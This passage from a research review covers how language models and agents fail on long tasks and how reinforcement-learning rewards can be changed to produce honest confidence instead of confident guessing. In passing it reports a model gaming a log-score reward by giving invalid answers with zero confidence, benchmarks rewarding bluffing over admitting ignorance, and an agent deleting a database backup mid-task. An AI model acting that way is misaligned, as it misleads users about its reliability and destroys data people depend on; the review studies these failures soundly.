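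Other remedies worked less well. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models without reasoning, but this works only in tasks where the last total contains all the information needed. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results. Some did better at first but then reached their text limit, and others made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Taking a majority vote at each turn helped only slightly.

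A final experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six without a chain of thought. The leading models of 2025 differed greatly in how many they could add when they used one.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
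| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column is calculated from the formula for $H$, which assumes independent errors. All four models are at least a year old, and their developers have replaced them. The task is also a little easier than a strict chain of 2,176 steps, because one can add numbers in any order and in groups. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, and again found that models failed almost completely without a chain of thought and did much better with one.

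They also looked for self-conditioning in recorded failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, the set of assistant tasks from the previous section, resemble self-conditioning, as do 33% of those in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. The team read annotations by hand to get these figures, and concedes that deciding which steps in such tasks count as wrong is a matter of judgement.

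### Counters, fingerprints and rows of identical letters

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with its reasoning switched off. At each step, the model had to number the record, add two integers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs, or when Serval repeated all 20 on a second machine. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose about sixfold after step 200. A single error rate $e$ for the whole task would therefore have combined an easy component with no errors and a harder one that was getting worse.

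The counter was nevertheless fragile. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, the model miscounted in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. In another experiment, he let the model reach step 100 and then replaced the count in its last answer with a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. When each later message stated the true count, the model returned to it after one or two steps. The model copied the latest number and added one, so it carried the mistake forward, and nothing in the system detected the error.

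*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) also found that models almost never corrected a wrong first answer, this time in written arithmetic procedures. The larger reasoning models were especially consistent in keeping their first answer. Averaged over the models tested, accuracy was about 43% lower on 95-step procedures than on 5-step ones.

MD5 is a harder test. It is a standard procedure that turns any text into a 128-bit fingerprint through 64 rounds of mixing. An error at any step changes the whole result, so nobody can get it right by luck. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b tools that did the arithmetic exactly. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. LeCun's formula predicts that a model with 99% accuracy per call would succeed in 14% of runs.

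Through one provider, 34 runs produced a fingerprint and 21 of those (62%) were right, which would correspond to 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, and nearly half of those stopped or got stuck in a loop within the first 24 calls. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%. Some of them were development runs that the researchers had cut short, so the true rate lies between 20% and 62%. Pai and Xian, who work at the company LeanMCP, describe the counts as provisional.

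A user can see that a run has failed when it stops without a result, but the 13 wrong fingerprints looked just like the 21 right ones. The most common new mistake was to put one of the four numbers in the wrong place when starting a new round. The tools then calculated correctly with the wrong number until the end. Seven long runs also jumped straight from round 39 to round 48, which none of the successful runs did. Independent random slips would not keep happening at the same point.

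Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. When the software removed that reasoning, the same model's success rate fell sharply. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first two dozen calls. This result seems to conflict with the findings of Sinha and colleagues, whose Qwen3 models did well without their earlier reasoning. One difference is that in the running-sum task, the last visible answer contains everything the model needs from its previous work. In the MD5 task, the tool calls show the four numbers, but the model has to work out which round it has reached and where each number now belongs.

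*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models without tools on a very simple task: counting identical items in a row, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. These results are consistent with *The Position Curse* (2026), in which Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion parameters or more counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly.

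Counting failures do not fit LeCun's formula. If each item carried the same small risk of error, the success rate would fall gradually, and the drop from 80% to 20% would span twice as many items as it takes for success to fall to 50%. In Dai and Fan's measurements, that drop spanned about a tenth of a model's counting capacity. Models counted almost without error up to their limit and then abruptly lost count. Many wrong answers were off by a round number, such as exactly 100, and others were round-number guesses.

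Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning did not help on the whole. The median change in capacity was zero, although the models wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They argue that the effect depends on whether a chain of thought can hold the information the task requires. When objects are swapped repeatedly, a model can write down where each one is after every swap, and 12 of 13 models tracked objects further with reasoning, typically by a factor of 4.6. When a model counts a row of identical letters, a note reading "37 so far" is of little use because nothing marks the letter it had reached.

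Dai and Fan tested language models on counting letters, which a one-line program does perfectly, because each item changes the total and the total can't be read from any single item. They suspect that long projects make a similar demand. As some evidence for this, across 24 models, those with higher counting capacity tend to complete longer realistic tasks, even after adjusting for general ability. But Dai and Fan found this link by screening 66 benchmarks, and it is unclear whether knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions at all. They present the connection as a hypothesis.

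### Half-lives and time horizons

The realistic tasks in that comparison come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The original set had 170 tasks, most of them in software, cybersecurity and machine learning.

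Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. An atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however old it is. Statisticians call such a risk a constant hazard rate. If an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute of work a human would need, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

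$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$, the 50% time horizon, acts as a half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. The hazard is the rate at which errors occur and stay unrepaired, which corresponds to $eu$ in the illustration above.

The model explains why an agent could do a day's work but not two days' work, even when the second is only the first done twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. The model also predicts that the time horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%, the horizon for 90% about a seventh, and the horizon for 99% about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model at the time, METR reported horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to the predicted third,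 given the noise.

A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. People may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also suggested that the pattern could come from pooling people of different ability. Weaker people fail early, so most successes on long tasks come from stronger people, and the pooled hazard falls even if each person's hazard is constant. Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty can also make an agent's hazard appear to fall, much as unequal tasks raised pass^k in the previous section.

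In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the agents. He did so because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which he describes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve from the same branch of statistics:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

The shape parameter $k$ describes how the hazard changes during a task. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard declines, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but nearly the same $k$ as older ones. If a human and a model had the same 50% horizon, the human would still do better on very long tasks and worse on very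 short ones.

The choice of curve matters a great deal for anyone who needs high reliability. METR reported a half-life of roughly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. For a model with a five-hour half-life, both formulas give 50% success on five-hour tasks by construction, but they predict different success rates for tasks of any other length.

| Shape $k$ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
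|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 97 minutes | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical model) | 45 minutes | 15 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (human) | 14 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 31% |

For the middle row, the 99% horizon comes from solving $2^{-(t/T_{50})^{0.6}} = 0.99$, which gives $t = 300 \times 0.0145^{1/0.6} \approx 0.26$ minutes. The human row shows why such extrapolations deserve limited trust. Its 99% horizon is a fifth of a second, and hardly any task is that short, so the figure reflects the shape of the curve more than human reliability.

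Ord warns that there is not enough data to determine which curve is right. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon about twenty times as long, or about five minutes for the model in the table. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Much of this uncertainty comes from the small test set. A model with a true success rate of 99% would fail fewer than two of 170 tasks on average, which is too few failures to determine the shape of the curve.

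### What METR's horizons show in 2026

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A March correction, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). Estimating a 50% horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models fail very few of the current ones.

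Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours. This is an extrapolation, and the ratio varies between models. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had an outstanding horizon at 50% but only an average one at 80%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) puts the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months. If the 50% and 99% horizons also grew at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about two years after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, and about three and a half years after it with a shape of 0.6.

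A horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. METR's early tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and put few limits on resources, and Ord doubted from the start that the results would carry over to other work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on computer work across several applications, supports his doubt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of its tasks that take under 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. Those two models still earned nearly half the available credit for partial progress. They did much of the work but failed because they didn't keep track of something, such as a setting that was not visible on the screen or one item of a long list.

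Agents also fail for different reasons as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. They gradually lengthened the tasks by adding steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together. They then had a language model classify the failures, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs. On longer tasks, most failures were errors of planning or memory. One agent, for instance, deleted a database backup before the data transfer had finished, so there was nothing to restore when the transfer failed.

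The running-sum task does not measure errors like that, and multiplying the success rates of short tasks would not predict them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents doing long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how agents' performance declines as tasks get longer. LeCun's formula and the hazard curves can describe existing results, but they give little guidance on how a model will do on longer or different tasks.

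## How training rewards confident errors, and how the reward can be changed

Unnoticed errors do the most harm in long tasks, but standard training gives a model little reason to flag its doubts. In pretraining, developers fit a base model to a large collection of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, partly with the kind of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable for a base model. They say post-training could remove these errors, but developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

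### Why a base model writes false statements

The argument assumes, in the model's favour, that every statement in the training text is true. Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set that are errors. A base model is a probability distribution over both sets, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to $E$.

Kalai and colleagues compare the task of writing valid statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Anyone can use the base model to take this test, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of items that this method gets wrong, then

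$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The proof covers the two ways the method can misclassify an item. If the method accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it will sometimes write it. If the method rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability and gives the difference to other statements. Valid statements below the threshold can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, which is very little when there are many more errors than valid statements. Most of the rest goes to errors.

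The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often training text and the model's own text lie above the threshold. If $\delta$ were large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better. Pretraining makes such easy improvements, so $\delta$ should end up small. Kalai and colleagues treat a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration.

An example with birthdays shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the method rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364 = 99.725\%$. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

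This argument applies to any program fitted to the distribution of a large body of text, not only to those that write one token at a time. It also covers errors that come from a weak model rather than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid such errors, but no model can work out a birthday it was never given. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which should raise the error rate further.

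### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model will face a fact it has never seen. The method estimates the chance of seeing something new from the share of observations that are of things seen only once. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. The estimated chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is then 20%.

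If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once roughly matches the share of questions that will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. The model may still get the birthdays it saw once right, since it may have memorised them. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong.

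For facts with no pattern, the full theorem holds with at least 99% probability. It includes a correction for the number $N$ of training examples:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of examples whose fact appears once and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With $s = 0.2$, 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method achieves an error rate close to $s$, so the bound can't be raised much.

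### What the impossibility results leave open

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of this theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). It did not cover questions put to the model or the answer "I don't know". In the title, "calibrated" refers to the probabilities that a base model gives to pieces of text, not to the confidence a model states, which the theorem allows to be perfectly calibrated.

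Kalai and colleagues cite several works claiming that hallucination is inevitable, including a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, which they connect with the limits of computation. Some problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key, are too hard for any practical program, so a system that had to answer every such question would get some wrong.

According to Kalai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) show that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model could avoid every invalid sentence by repeating a few safe ones, but it would then leave out most valid sentences.

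These results apply to models that must answer everything, match the distribution of their training text or cover the full range of valid output. None of them prevents a model from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a list of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and the theorem does not apply to it because its output does not match the distribution of ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

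Abstaining still means answering fewer questions. If a model lacks the facts for 20% of the questions and abstains on exactly those, it makes no errors and answers the other 80%. To do this, it must be good at telling which questions it can answer correctly. Otherwise, it will either give false answers or withhold many true ones.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Post-training can teach a base model to abstain, but most tests give no credit for it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Any chance above zero favors guessing, so a model that abstains whenever it is unsure will score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

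Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. The team therefore doubts that adding hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

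They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions would name a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The table gives the expected score for three answers.

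| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Some school and university entrance exams have long used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule and state the threshold in every question, so that one model can adapt to all the penalties. If the threshold is hidden, cautious and bold models will do better under different penalties, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair.

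The argument about grading identifies an incentive, but not how many hallucinations it causes. It also treats each answer as right, wrong or withheld, although a writer can hedge or leave out a doubtful point. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still has a better expected score than withholding an answer when the search fails.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same right-or-wrong scoring directly in training, so researchers can change the reward and observe the effect.

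### From a penalty to a reward for honest confidence

The most direct change is to train a model with the penalty rule. Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance Seed, the research group of TikTok's parent company, tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a random threshold in each prompt, but this didn't work. Although the model learnt to abstain more often, the threshold had little effect on its behaviour. It refused too many questions even when the threshold was zero and a wrong answer carried no penalty, and a higher threshold did not improve the ratio of right to wrong answers.

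The team had more success when the model stated a confidence $q$ with each answer and a program compared it with the threshold afterwards. The program counts the answer as given if $q$ is at least $t$ and as withheld otherwise. To keep the penalties from growing without limit, Wu and colleagues changed the units of the rule, so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one $2t - 1$. For any fixed $t$, it still pays to answer exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer with confidence $q$ earns

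$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2,$$

and the same calculation for a wrong answer gives $-q^2$.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already arrived at this reward from the Brier score. The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls its method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

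$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

This equals $2q - q^2$ when the answer is right and $-q^2$ when it is wrong, as above. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating the true probability, $q = p$. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. If it states those probabilities as its confidence, the two answers earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average. If it gives the better answer but states 100% confidence, it earns 0.20. Under ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the better answer would earn 0.60 at any stated confidence.

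RLCR still rewards a model for answering when it is unsure. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model reports 30% confidence, which is more than the zero earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and reported with zero confidence. The model therefore keeps guessing, but it is also rewarded for reporting how likely each guess is to be right, so the user can decide which ones to ignore.

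Most other scoring rules for confidence need more care than the Brier score. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest best attempt earns less than 0 on average unless its chance of being right is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, it learnt to give the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. On real questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse,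 though it did slightly worse than RLCR. A version with no correctness term fell to zero accuracy.

### RLCR against ordinary reinforcement learning

For their main experiments, the MIT team trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model. They trained one on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often lack information. They trained the other copy on mathematics problems. They then tested each copy on its own subject and on several datasets it had not been trained on, such as trivia and graduate-level science.

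| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, own subject | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none (before training) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| – | none (before training) | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
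| Mathematics | right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The untrained model appears twice because the two experiments used different test sets. RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on the subject it trained on, and made the model's confidence much more useful. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its AUROC was about 0.5, so its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

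Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but their figures support this only for subjects outside the training data. On the training subject, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 in one comparison and from 0.39 to 0.26 in another, probably because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near its maximum. The same near-constant confidence looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, only because every method scored about 90%.

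Most of the improvement came from the changed reward, not from the written analysis of doubts. When the team asked the ordinarily trained HotpotQA model to write such an analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the RLCR model from writing one, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

An alternative to changing the reward is to have a separate model judge the finished answers. The researchers trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to do this. On mathematics, it separated right from wrong answers better than plain RLCR (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR was slightly better (0.60 against 0.55), and it needs only one model.

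RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 to 0.25 on unfamiliar subjects is still high. Also on these subjects, when the HotpotQA model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. The next section discusses whether these models have learnt to track their own reasoning or just the kind of question.

### Later variants and the cost in accuracy

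Wu and colleagues tested their version on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The Qwen3 model trained with it had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.79 for the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its calibration error was 0.18, against 0.56, and its accuracy was 39.5%, against 36.1%. They also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, though it had trained only on mathematics. It answered 5.8% of them correctly, and its AUROC was 0.70, against 0.56 before training.

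The team goes too far in concluding from this that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects and doesn't depend on knowledge. A user who accepted every SimpleQA answer with a confidence of at least 50% and rejected the others would have sorted only 54% of the answers correctly. Most of the mistakes would have been wrong answers that the user accepted. The figure was 14% before training, so some of the skill did transfer.

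The group also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution. The training data didn't mark which steps were right, so the reward had to come from the final answer. The step confidences can be multiplied to get an overall confidence. A wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step then gets 11% overall, which is reasonable, but no single step looks suspicious. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall one instead encourages the model to single out its weakest step. This rule gave an AUROC of 0.79 for separating right steps from wrong ones, as judged by GPT-5, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

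CALIBER, by Finlay and colleagues at Cohere, trains a model to state its confidence before and after it reasons. The first estimate earns more reward the closer it is to the model's success rate over several attempts at the question. The second earns more the closer it is to 1 if the answer is right, or to 0 if it is wrong. The table shows their results for mathematics, the subject of the training data, using the second estimate.

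| Model size | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | right or wrong | 78.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 7 billion | RLCR | 78.6% | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion | CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 30 billion | right or wrong | 83.3% | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 82.6% | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 30 billion | CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.80 | 0.02 |

In the larger model, CALIBER's advantage over RLCR nearly disappeared on mathematics but remained on unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, the 30-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.03 with CALIBER and 0.13 with RLCR. When the researchers swapped the two targets to check that the pairing of question and target mattered, calibration error rose on all three unfamiliar datasets for both models.

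In the MIT experiments, rewarding honest confidence barely reduced accuracy, but other teams have found larger losses. In the Cohere experiments, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA was 60% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 43% with RLCR and 58% with CALIBER. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and it reached 59.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.1% with RLCR. For two Qwen models, the loss was two points or less. The size of the loss evidently depends on the model, and none of these papers establishes why.

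Lee and Lee, at Korea University, try to reduce the loss by asking for a second confidence, $r$, in the reasoning itself. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1\,(q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \lambda_2\,r^2 & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. A model then earns less for being sure of an answer whose reasoning it doubts. The Llama model recovered to 56.7% accuracy, and its calibration error on unfamiliar subjects fell from 0.28 with RLCR to 0.19.

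The extra penalty also removes RLCR's guarantee that a model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. With both weights set to 1, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has its highest expected reward when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. Part of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from lowering confidence in general, which helps because these models start out overconfident. AUROC, which is unaffected by such shifts, improved less consistently. It rose from 0.76 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, but only from 0.80 to 0.81 for the Llama model.

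### Too few confidence values to learn from

RLCR's reward is highest on average when a model states the true probability that its answer is correct, but the model can learn only from the confidence values it produces. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that reasoning models produce very few different values. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B and two other open models. Each model gave most of its answers one of a few high confidence values, even when the answer was wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%.

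Suppose the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that this value earns $u_i$ on average. If $J$ is the average reward over all the values, the push that training gives to value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training only weakly reinforces a confidence value that the model rarely states, however good that value would be. For example, a model might solve a question 30% of the time but state 95% confidence in 99 responses out of 100 and 30% in the other one. Training would then push it towards 30% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated each value half the time.

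After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still used few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues say RLCR reduced calibration error during training without improving discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In their own benchmark results, however, average AUROC on mathematics, a measure of discrimination, rose from 0.72 before RLCR to 0.82 after.

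Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found that their HotpotQA model used the whole range of confidence after RLCR. They started from a base model and made many questions unanswerable, which may have led the model to try low confidence values more often. When they repeated the training with Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.23, compared with 0.03 for the older model. This fits the idea that a model's initial behavior limits what the reward can achieve.

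Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. For a question solved 30% of the time, right answers get 65% and wrong ones 15%. The researchers select equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns confidence from all of these examples but reasoning only from those with right answers, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

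This preparation improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reward schemes tested. For RLCR, the calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. Preparation alone, without reinforcement learning, made discrimination on other subjects worse.

Finlay and colleagues had a similar problem with CALIBER. Early in training, the confidence the model stated before reasoning collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They solved this by initially rewarding only that confidence estimate, for the first 400 of 500 training steps in the smaller model.

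### From experiments to deployed models

All of these experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters. Two of the teams work at ByteDance and Cohere, which develop their own models, but their results come from models trained for the studies and do not establish what reward either company uses in its products. The behaviour of a finished model is only weak evidence about how it was trained. When Wu and colleagues prompted leading models from 2025 for their confidence on BeyondAIME, accuracy rose clearly with confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini and hardly at all for the others. A reward for calibration could produce that pattern, but so could other differences in data or training.

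## What internal signals and repeated answers reveal about errors

Training can improve the confidence a model states, but researchers can also estimate its uncertainty without asking for a number. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to predict whether an answer is right. All three methods catch some errors, but they do much worse when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

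### Token probabilities and the word "true"

Token probabilities cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway. The simplest score is their product over an answer's $L$ tokens, but this penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a ten-token answer 0.60, although the model was equally sure at each step. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

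$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln p(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})\Bigr).$$

Both answers then score 1/0.95 = 1.05, and lower values mean more confidence.

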